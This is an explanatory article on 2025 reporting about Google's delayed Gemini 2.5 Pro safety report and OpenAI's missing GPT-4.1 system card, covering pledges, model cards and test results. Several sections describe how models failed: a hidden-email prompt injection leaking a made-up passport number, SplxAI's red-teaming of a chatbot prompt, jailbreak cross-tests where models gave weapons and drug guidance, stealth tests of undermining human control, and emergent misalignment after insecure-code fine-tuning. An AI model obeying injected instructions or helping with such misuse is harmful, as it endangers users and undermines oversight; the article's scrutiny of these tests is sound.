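# Kyle Wiggers's 2025 reporting on missing and thin AI safety reports

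## Kyle Wiggers, safety reports and what the companies had promised

In April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch ran several stories about AI companies that had released new models to the public while publishing little or nothing about how they had tested them for danger. Kyle Wiggers, then the site's AI editor, wrote the 17 April story, "Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say"; *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, lists it under his name. It was about Google's belated report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its newest language model. One of the experts was Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the research institute IAPS, and IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* records the interview. Two weeks earlier another TechCrunch reporter, Maxwell Zeff, had written that Google was shipping Gemini models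 faster than the safety reports on them. By 15 April the site had also reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released its model GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer who posted that headline on his blog, found the omission "a little concerning".

The missing reports were news because Google and OpenAI had told governments and the public to expect them. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a Fortune story of 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the Gemini release as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google was promoting the model as its most capable yet. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, a commentary from the same month, called it the most significant release its writer could think of that came without any safety information. Only two months before,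 OpenAI had written in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems", "system card" being its name for a safety report.

Wiggers had covered artificial intelligence for years by then. He was a senior staff writer at VentureBeat, another technology news site, before he started at TechCrunch on 28 March 2022, according to *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch* (Roush, 2022), a notice on the media-trade site Talking Biz News. *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) announced his appointment on 13 March 2025. On 6 June, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* (Roush, 2025) reported that he would leave the following week for a communications job, so he held the post for about three months. He had been gone for more than two months by late August, when Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse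 Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that a group of British lawmakers had made that accusation over the Gemini report.

### What a safety report is

A safety report is any document a developer publishes that describes a particular model's safety tests and risks. Companies give these reports several names, which journalists often use interchangeably.

The oldest of the names is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019. Eight of the nine authors had Google addresses. They wanted every trained model to come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data and measures behind its test results, and ethical considerations. They were mainly worried about bias. Face-recognition systems had gone on sale with errors that fell mostly on darker-skinned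 women, and buyers had no way to learn this beforehand. So they wanted developers to break test results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex. One of their two worked examples was a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. They concluded that developers should update the card with each new release, which bears directly on what Google did in 2025.

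OpenAI's system cards grew out of this idea and soon outgrew its length. The term was not wholly new; in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a footnote credits earlier work on both model cards and system cards. The word "system" signals a wider subject: the model together with the usage policies, access controls and monitoring around it. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, many of them for red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The card compares an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, with the version that OpenAI launched. It covers a dozen or so kinds of risk, from false statements to weapons and cyberattacks. It also gives the result of a preliminary test by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. (Probably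 not yet, was the conclusion.)

A technical report is a longer paper on how a developer built and tested a model. The two kinds of document can overlap, as when OpenAI (2023) placed the GPT-4 system card at the back of its technical report. Google issues a short model card for a model and a separate technical report once per model family, with the fuller account of severe risks in the technical report. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for instance, compares Google's test results with the "critical capability levels" of its Frontier Safety Framework, the thresholds at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A reader who has only the model card may therefore lack the information most relevant to catastrophic risk.

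Mitchell and colleagues expected their readers to include developers choosing a model to build on, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. Ordinary customers read the reports too. Reece called system cards "fascinating" and valued the openness even if they "don't paint a perfect picture".

That reservation is fair, because the developer picks the tests, runs most of them and writes the account, and readers can seldom check it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that a card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommended outside audits alongside it. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4 card was "not comprehensive" and that its examples were cherry-picked to illustrate particular harms.

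A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge, whatever it knows, so the score doesn't show what the model could do if someone removed the refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) criticizes Google's report on the earlier Gemini 1.5 on these grounds. Google ran its dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, only on versions with safeguards in place, although customers could remove those safeguards by retraining the model on data of their choosing. Google also wrote that the model refused more often than its predecessors, but gave no refusal rates. A published report can thus leave open whether a model could help cause severe harm without its safeguards. Having no report is worse, because outsiders then cannot even see which tests the developer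 chose.

### Three pledges

Google and OpenAI were among the seven companies that made the first pledge, to the White House in July 2023, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, issued its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Nolan and Kahn list Google among the companies that committed to follow it. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced commitments from 16 companies, again including Google and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). All three sets of commitments were voluntary, and binding duties to publish came only later.

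| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | "The most advanced AI systems", with no further definition | General-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced |
| What to publish | A report on every significant new public release: safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks, results of adversarial testing | A transparency report on every significant new release, with similar contents plus risks to human rights | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; how the company assesses and handles severe risks; what part outsiders play |
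| Date | None | None, though companies should keep reports up to date | None for reports on models; a general safety framework by the next summit, in France |
| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability results that it would not be responsible to disclose | No specific one for these reports; companies follow the code "in line with a risk-based approach" | Details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, out of proportion to the benefit to society |

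None of the texts mentions a model card or a system card, so a company may choose its own format. Under the White House and Seoul texts, a company may withhold particular findings, but neither exception excuses publishing nothing. Under the Seoul text, the company should still share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government.

The lack of a deadline is a more serious weakness. In Seoul the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but they didn't say when they would tell the public what they had found. A company that publishes two months late can correctly say that it never promised a date. But according to the White House text, the reports are meant to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems "they use or interact with". Even a good report comes too late for people who have already used the model for weeks.

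The G7 code is worded even more loosely. It describes itself as voluntary guidance, and most of its text on reporting sets out what companies "should" do. To monitor the code, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, invites companies to fill in a voluntary questionnaire, which it estimates takes three to four hours.

The White House pledge had no monitoring. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to assess compliance after the fact. It broke the pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using what each had published up to the end of that year. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, against an average of 53%. The paper also found much of the pledge's wording too vague to show what would count as keeping a promise, and its own indicators reflect that problem. Seven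 of them cover whether a company has publicly reported its safety evaluations, limitations and so on, but none covers when the report appeared. A company could therefore score well and still release its next model with no report, which is roughly what OpenAI did a few months later.

### Two gaps in the wording

Most of the later argument is about two questions that the pledges leave open. One is how powerful a model must be before the pledges apply.

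The White House text of July 2023 sets the threshold at the "current industry frontier" and names examples, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, identified this explicit focus on frontier models as a notable feature of the announcement. "Current" could mean either July 2023 or the day a model is released. Under the first reading, a major new model in 2025 would usually be covered. Under the second, a model is covered only if it beats every other model on the market, so one that only matches the leader is exempt. Nolan and Kahn took the second, narrower reading and still judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered.

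Later texts changed the threshold without settling who decides whether a model meets it. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compared a new model with the best that the same company had already made. That wording was for the newcomers; OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July version. The Seoul definition is the broadest of the three because it includes models that merely match the most advanced ones. It provides no benchmark score or other measurable test and no outside body to decide, so in practice the developer judges whether its own model is at the frontier.

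OpenAI's past practice suggests a broad view of what counts as a frontier model. The system cards it listed in February 2025 included one for Sora, which generates video, and one for Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In April a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to the trade press article *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*.

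The other question is when a model counts as released. Companies often let the public use a model under a label such as "experimental" or "preview" before they call it finished. The White House text covers "public releases", the G7 code covers "releases" and the Seoul text covers models that a company deploys, but none of them deals with this stage. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because Google considered it an "experimental" release.

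This argument has some merit, because a preview may change within weeks and a careful report on it would soon be out of date. The G7 code also gives it some support. The red-teaming results the code covers are those used to judge whether a model is fit to move "beyond the development stage", and a company might claim that an experimental model is still in that stage. But a company that opens an unfinished system to the public has, if anything, a stronger reason to disclose what its tests have found. The toxicity classifier supports this view, because the early version was the one with the serious faults. The risks to users depend on whether they can use the model, not on the developer's label for it. By this measure, the relevant date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 25 March 2025, when Google made it available to anyone for free.

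## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report and what it left out

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google called the model its most intelligent yet and reported that it ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. By the end of March, every user of the Gemini app had access to this "experimental" release, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*. Transformer pointed out that week that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement.

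Google then published its safety information in stages. In August, TIME magazine reconstructed the sequence and dated the first expansion of the model card to 28 April.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, with no safety report |
| 16 April | 22 | A short model card, with no results from dangerous-capability evaluations |
| 28 April | 34 | A 17-page card that included those results |
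| 9 May | 45 | A revised card, which also covered a new version of the model dated 6 May |
| June | At most 93 | The technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family |

### The criticism and Google's replies

Google's first defence was that it had tested the model and would publish the report later. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the model had been through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The testing consisted of evaluations during development and "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the development team. No report had appeared when Nolan and Kahn published the statement a week later. They had also asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model, but the spokesperson had not answered.

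Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave the "experimental" explanation. According to TIME, she said that Google releases a model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model, and publishes a card on its tests when the production version launches. But "limited" hardly fits a release to hundreds of millions of free users. The "experimental" label also doesn't explain why Google published the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) only on 15 April, when that older model was already in general release.

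Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the industry with makers of cars and planes, telling Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush such a product to market and look into its safety afterwards. If Google did test Gemini before release, the comparison is unfair to it on that point. It is more apt on proof, because an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before passengers board, whereas people who used Gemini in March had only Google's word.

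*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card of 16 April "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He offered two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and might still not have finished them, or it might have finished them but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users.

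Later events are evidence against a new policy. Google published the results on 28 April, while it still called the model a preview and weeks after every Gemini app user had gained access to it. It is less clear whether the tests were unfinished in March. The expanded card came twelve days after the first, which was enough time either to finish some tests or to write up completed ones.

Peter Wildeford's comments in Wiggers's TechCrunch story of 17 April covered the AI industry as well as Google. His institute, IAPS, says they highlighted "growing concerns about industry practices around AI risk disclosures and public accountability".

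Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". The pledges set no deadline for such reports, so the denial is defensible on a literal reading. Bankston quickly pointed out a problem with reporting once per family. Developers often retrain a model for a special purpose, such as coding, and the retrained version can behave very differently from the original. If Google tests and reports only on the family, nobody outside the company will know about those differences. Google did somewhat better than he feared with the version of 6 May, for which it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests and added the results to the card.

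### What the first card contained

The original 16 April version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages, about two of them on safety. Google listed the kinds of evaluation it had carried out, and one bullet point names the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. No results from those evaluations follow. On the first page, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

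The card available on 16 April does have some safety results, but they concern everyday content rules, such as those on hate speech, sexual material and harassment. Google reported that the model broke these rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, an earlier model. It said the main safety limitations were "over-refusals and tone", meaning that the model sometimes declined harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

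### The alert threshold

The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is much more informative. It includes results in the framework's four risk areas, and Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level in any of them.

Google's experts judged the model's answers about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more detailed and accurate than those of its predecessors, and potentially able to lower some barriers for a poorly resourced attacker. However, the model did not "consistently or completely" get such an attacker through the hardest stages. In tests of whether it could undermine human control, the model succeeded at two of five challenges that required stealth and two of eleven that required an understanding of its own situation. The card's summary table gives it an average score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning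 research tasks, where 1 is a good human-written solution. The text a few pages later gives its performance as roughly 10–30% of that of human experts. Google noted that it had recalculated the figure in the table, but did not reconcile the two figures.

Cybersecurity was the exception. There the model crossed an alert threshold, and this is the most important thing the April card left out.

Google DeepMind tests its models for severe risks at intervals, so it sets an alert threshold far enough below the critical capability level to allow for progress between rounds. If a model stays under the threshold, Google can assume that no model it builds before the next round will reach the critical level. That assumption depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly, and Google can no longer rely on it once a model crosses the threshold. The company wrote that revisions over the next few months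 might reach the critical level, and that it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

A model reaches the critical level, "Cyber Uplift Level 1", if it can help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks for a tenth or less of what they would cost with the AI tools of 2024. To estimate this, Google used a new set of challenges from an outside vendor, covering skills such as reconnaissance and staying hidden after a break-in. The March model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which were at the level of an experienced professional. Google reasoned that a model that fails most of the hard challenges still lacks skills that real attacks require. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check how close the model came, because the card does not give the score that triggers the alert or the score that would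 amount to the critical level.

The warning had not come true by early 2026, at least on Google's own tests. Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reached the alert threshold, but Google judged that neither reached the critical level, according to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card to 19 February 2026.

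The cards do not show when Google learned that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the threshold. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release" and included the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations in the list. This suggests that it had the cyber results by 25 March. In the May card, Google dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework from the list to a separate sentence with no date. The change may mean little, since Google used the same wording in its card for another model. But the spokesperson's 2 April statement had also named only development and assurance evaluations as complete before the release.

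In the May card, Google also wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 on the basis of the Gemini 2.0 tests, which the framework's logic allows, and found the cyber result afterwards. Or it may have known the result in March and withheld a warning for a month. Neither possibility means that the model was too dangerous to release by Google's own standard, but they are different failings, and a dated list of tests would have shown which one occurred, if either did.

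### One model, two sets of scores

Google's everyday safety scores also changed between the two cards. The scores below are for the model described in the April card, which a footnote in the May card identifies as "Experimental (03-25)". Each score is the difference from Gemini 1.5 Pro in percentage points, which Google calls an "absolute percentage".

| Automated test | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
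| Rule violations, text prompts | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Rule violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Rule violations, image prompts | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

A minus sign means an improvement in the first three rows, and a plus sign means an improvement in the last two. On image prompts, where a user supplies a picture and the model replies in text, most of the reported improvement disappeared.

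The model was the same, so the new results did not mean it had become less safe. Google explained in the May card that it had improved its evaluations by refining the automated grader and updating the sets of questions, and it warned that the new results were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. After the revision, the reported improvement on text prompts nearly doubled, while the improvement on image prompts shrank. A gain of three or four points on these tests therefore depends heavily on how Google runs them.

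It is much harder to say which figure is nearer the truth. The newer tests may well be better, but Google published neither the questions nor the grader's error rate. It also gave only the differences between models, not the underlying rates. For image prompts in the April test, Google would have printed −4.2 whether the rate of rule-breaking fell from 10% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.8% with the new model, a large improvement, or from 50% to 45.8%, which hardly anyone would notice. Because each score compares two models, a change in the older model's result could have moved it just as easily as a change in the newer one's.

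In June the technical report, also called *Gemini 2.5*, put image violations for Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.8 points above those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the improvement reported earlier had become a small deterioration. This time the model had probably changed too, since Google had tied the report to the finished version. Google added that its reviewers had found none of the violations egregious.

The technical report does give some actual rates, which support Google's claim of progress better than anything in the cards. In one exercise, Google had other Gemini models try to provoke forbidden answers on dangerous topics. Those models succeeded 24.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.5% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates come from deliberate attacks, so ordinary users would see far fewer such answers.

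In another experiment, Google's testers sent a simulated user an email with hidden instructions. These were designed to make the model pass on private information, in this case a made-up passport number, when the user asked for a summary of recent messages. The best version of the attack worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8% of 500 scenarios. That was a clear improvement on the older model, but still a good reason not to let the new one read and send email unsupervised. Google published the result about three months after the March release, when users would have wanted to know about the risk.

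### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google reported more rule violations for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, than for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), as updated on 26 June, violations in the preview version of 17 April were 4.1 points higher on text prompts and 9.6 points higher on image prompts. In the finished version, the gaps widened to 8.7 and 12.9 points.

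Google attributed the additional violations to training the new models to refuse less. Gemini 2.0 had turned down many harmless requests, and a model that answers more requests will also answer more that it should refuse. The finished Flash scored 33.5 points higher than its predecessor at following instructions while remaining safe. Google's staff also reviewed the flagged answers and judged that the additional violations were overwhelmingly either false alarms or "not egregious", and that they clustered around explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. In the separate assurance evaluations, the new model's safety was similar to the older model's.

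This is a reasonable account of a real trade-off, and Google deserves some credit for publishing figures that made its product look worse. But the reassurance rests on Google's own reading of answers nobody else has seen. The choice of comparison also matters. In the technical report, Google compared the same model with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, and text violations were 8.2 points lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been 12.7 points lower on that measure, so the newer model was still worse than 2.0 Flash, but readers have to do the subtraction to see it.

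Google did not run separate dangerous-capability evaluations for Flash. Because Flash was less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google relied on the Pro results. That makes sense, but it meant that neither model had published results on severe risks until 28 April.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI published an open letter to Google DeepMind from 60 members of the UK Parliament, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. According to Fortune, the letter called the delay a "failure to honour" the commitments Google had made at the Seoul summit and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, told TIME that other companies also worried the group, but that it had singled out Google DeepMind because the company is based in London.

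The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose which government bodies and other outsiders test each model, and when. The first two requests are more proposals for better rules than complaints about broken ones, because they would close gaps in the wording of the pledges.

The request about outside testers has a firmer basis, because Google had promised in Seoul to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing its models' risks. The April card mentions no outside testers. The expanded card refers to "third party external testers" without naming them, and the technical report mentions unnamed independent groups, including "a government body". For five months, Google did not say who the testers were.

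Google DeepMind told Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said that outsiders, including the British government's AI Security Institute, took part in "rigorous safety checks" on its models, including Gemini 2.5. The company also disclosed to TIME, for the first time, that it had given the institute the model only after its release on 25 March, so the institute could not have found problems before the public had access. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME did not report when they did their work.

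## OpenAI's GPT-4.1: no report for a model "not at the frontier"

Google was late with its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted that the model needed one. OpenAI, however, released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would get no system card of its own.

At first OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 only through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own software. It released two smaller versions, mini and nano, at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presented the new models as better than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board", especially at writing code and following instructions, and recommended them for powering agents. The appendix has results under six headings, from academic knowledge to vision, none of which is safety.

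Kahn and Nolan reported the company's reasoning. OpenAI did not count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. (A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers.)

### How GPT-4.1 compared with other models

The scores below come from OpenAI's announcement and from the May card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Google listed its rivals' published results. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

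| Model | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | 69.5% | 38.0% |
| o1 | 75.7% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 84.0% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| o3 | 83.3% | 69.1% |

Companies run the software test in different ways, so small gaps between their models mean little. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. Counting those as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%.

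GPT-4.1 trailed o3 by 17 points on the science questions and 14.5 on the software test. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1, so o3 was not yet part of the public frontier when GPT-4.1 came out. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already available, and both were well ahead of GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* noted that OpenAI had left Claude out of its comparison.

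"Not a frontier model" was a fair description of GPT-4.1 as a whole, but its coding ability is the best argument against that description. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 beat every older OpenAI model in the announcement, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Coding skill matters for safety because it is useful for cyberattacks and for building better AI.

### Whether a weaker model needs a report

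A model behind the frontier can still have risks that its users should know about. OpenAI's argument is stronger for some kinds of risk than for others.

OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was not at the frontier holds up quite well for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-4.1 scored lower than o3 on all six benchmarks for which Google listed both models, so it is unlikely to have crossed a threshold that o3 did not.

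Kahn and Nolan instead compared GPT-4.1 with an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though not enough to prevent its release, and was now advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable. Kahn and Nolan concluded that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1 crossed the thresholds. They were right that the GPT-4o results were not enough to tell, but the o3 results come fairly close. OpenAI could have explained this in a page or two, much as Google did in its card for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

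The argument is much weaker for everyday misuse. How readily a model helps with a harmful request depends on its training as well as its ability. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about its safety policies before responding to a potentially unsafe request. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so there was no good reason to assume it would resist such requests as well as o3. OpenAI said that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, but GPT-4.1 was a different model, so that work could not replace an assessment of GPT-4.1 itself.

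OpenAI had also applied a looser standard only weeks earlier, when it published a safety report for GPT-4.5. That model, released as a "research preview", scored below o1 and o3-mini on both tests in the table, so it would hardly have counted as a frontier model by the standard OpenAI applied to GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes "extensive safety evaluations" before release and reports no significant increase in risk over existing models. OpenAI might reply that GPT-4.5 was unusually large and therefore harder to predict. But on 14 April the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in three months, and it recommended GPT-4.1 as similar or better on many key capabilities and much cheaper, so developers who took that advice moved from a model with a safety report to one without.

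### Whether the pledges covered it

In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a question about the missing report by referring to two company documents.

OpenAI's 2023 blog post on the White House pledge used the ambiguous phrase "current industry frontier". If "current" means the day of release, the pledge did not cover GPT-4.1, which was behind both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude. If it means July 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's model, the pledge almost certainly did cover it. GPT-4.1 also did not meet the broader Seoul definition. According to OpenAI, it had the best result so far on a test of understanding long videos, but it did not match the leaders overall. So OpenAI has a respectable case that it broke neither pledge, if one accepts the narrower reading of the White House text.

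The other document was the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It focuses on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. That would be a sensible reason to test GPT-4.1 less. But OpenAI described o3 as the first launch under this version, and GPT-4.1 came out two days before o3, so the spokesperson was apparently defending the release with a policy that had not yet taken effect.

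Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower complaint in posts on X that CyberScoop quoted. He accepted that people could disagree about whether a company needs to test fine-tuned models, meaning existing models it has trained further. He also thought it was better to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But he wanted OpenAI to be "clearer about having backed off" what it had promised.

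### Tests of the released model

Within ten days of the release, two outside groups had published or described findings about GPT-4.1, and Wiggers covered both in TechCrunch on 23 April. The groups were SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and a team led by the researcher Owain Evans, which had studied retrained versions of the model.

For *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), SplxAI's researchers invented a financial firm and wrote its chatbot a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model. They instructed the chatbot to stick to finance, reject attempts to get around the rules, and protect secrets such as an administrator's login. They then ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks, in 11 categories, against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

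They tried three versions of the prompt:

- With the original prompt, GPT-4.1 failed far more tests than GPT-4o. SplxAI's summary puts the difference at more than double, while the main text puts it at three times.
- With a prompt lightly edited to follow OpenAI's advice for the new model, GPT-4.1 did no better, and failed three times as many tests as GPT-4o.
- With a prompt rewritten from scratch for GPT-4.1, the model rejected most of the attacks. SplxAI did not test GPT-4o with this one.

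The models differed most on requests unrelated to the chatbot's job. GPT-4o carried out about 9% of them and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%. SplxAI says this is because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, while GPT-4o is better at guessing what a developer would not want. A developer can easily list the tasks a chatbot should perform, but not everything it should refuse.

This account is plausible, though SplxAI's name for one of the two worst categories, "intentional misuse", makes many of the failures sound more alarming than they were. The examples in the report include answering trivia questions and converting units. A bank would not want its chatbot to write code for customers, but nobody is in danger if it does. SplxAI also tested only one chatbot, began with a prompt designed for the older model, kept its full list of attacks private, and had a commercial interest in finding problems.

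The practical warning is still a good one. Dominik Jurinčić, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that his team needed four to five hours to produce an effective prompt. Many businesses would switch models and keep their old instructions. SplxAI complained that OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned any need to change them. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did advise developers to be "explicit and specific" with GPT-4.1, which testers had found more literal. But OpenAI did not warn them that safeguards written for GPT-4o might stop working. A system card could have included that warning, since OpenAI's cards normally include tests of whether a model puts a developer's instructions above a user's.

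More serious evidence came in August, when OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published tests of each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini had all cooperated with simulated misuse, giving detailed instructions for making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended.

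These results need some caution. Both companies had switched off or relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards, and OpenAI (2025) warned against treating behaviour in deliberately difficult tests as representative of real use. Anthropic did not try to measure whether the harmful plans would succeed. GPT-4o had the same weakness, so the tests are not evidence that GPT-4.1 was worse than the model it replaced. But they do undermine the idea that a weaker model needs less scrutiny, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3 and more willing to help with an attack. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation for this, because o4-mini is a reasoning model too.

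### GPT-4.1 after retraining on insecure code

Evans's group studied the effects of fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Evans described training models on code with security holes and then asking them eight questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers were "misaligned", meaning hostile or otherwise contrary to what the developers intended.

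The group also trained comparison models, including one that had learned to accept harmful requests. These gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions, so the insecure code seems to have had an effect of its own. After training on the insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only some of the time, while GPT-4.1 gave them substantially more often.

Researchers had deliberately retrained that model on bad data, so the finding does not mean that the GPT-4.1 OpenAI released would give such answers to an ordinary customer. Later researchers retrained GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code to get a misaligned model for another experiment, reported in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

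The effect is also not limited to GPT-4.1. In its own study, OpenAI found that training a model to give wrong answers in any one of many narrow fields could make it misaligned more broadly, while training it to give correct answers did not. This suggests little risk for a company that fine-tunes a model on good data, but more for one that uses, say, years of its own old code without checking it for security holes.

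Evans's result supports the criticism of OpenAI less strongly than SplxAI's does. A typical system card describes the model as the company releases it, so it might well not have included a test of this kind. Evans's result does give developers a reason to want such a test, at least if OpenAI expects them to retrain the model for their own purposes.

### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, 30 days after the API release, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users. GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all users, including those on the free plan, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI defended the decision not to publish a system card, but the company did launch a web page with safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1.

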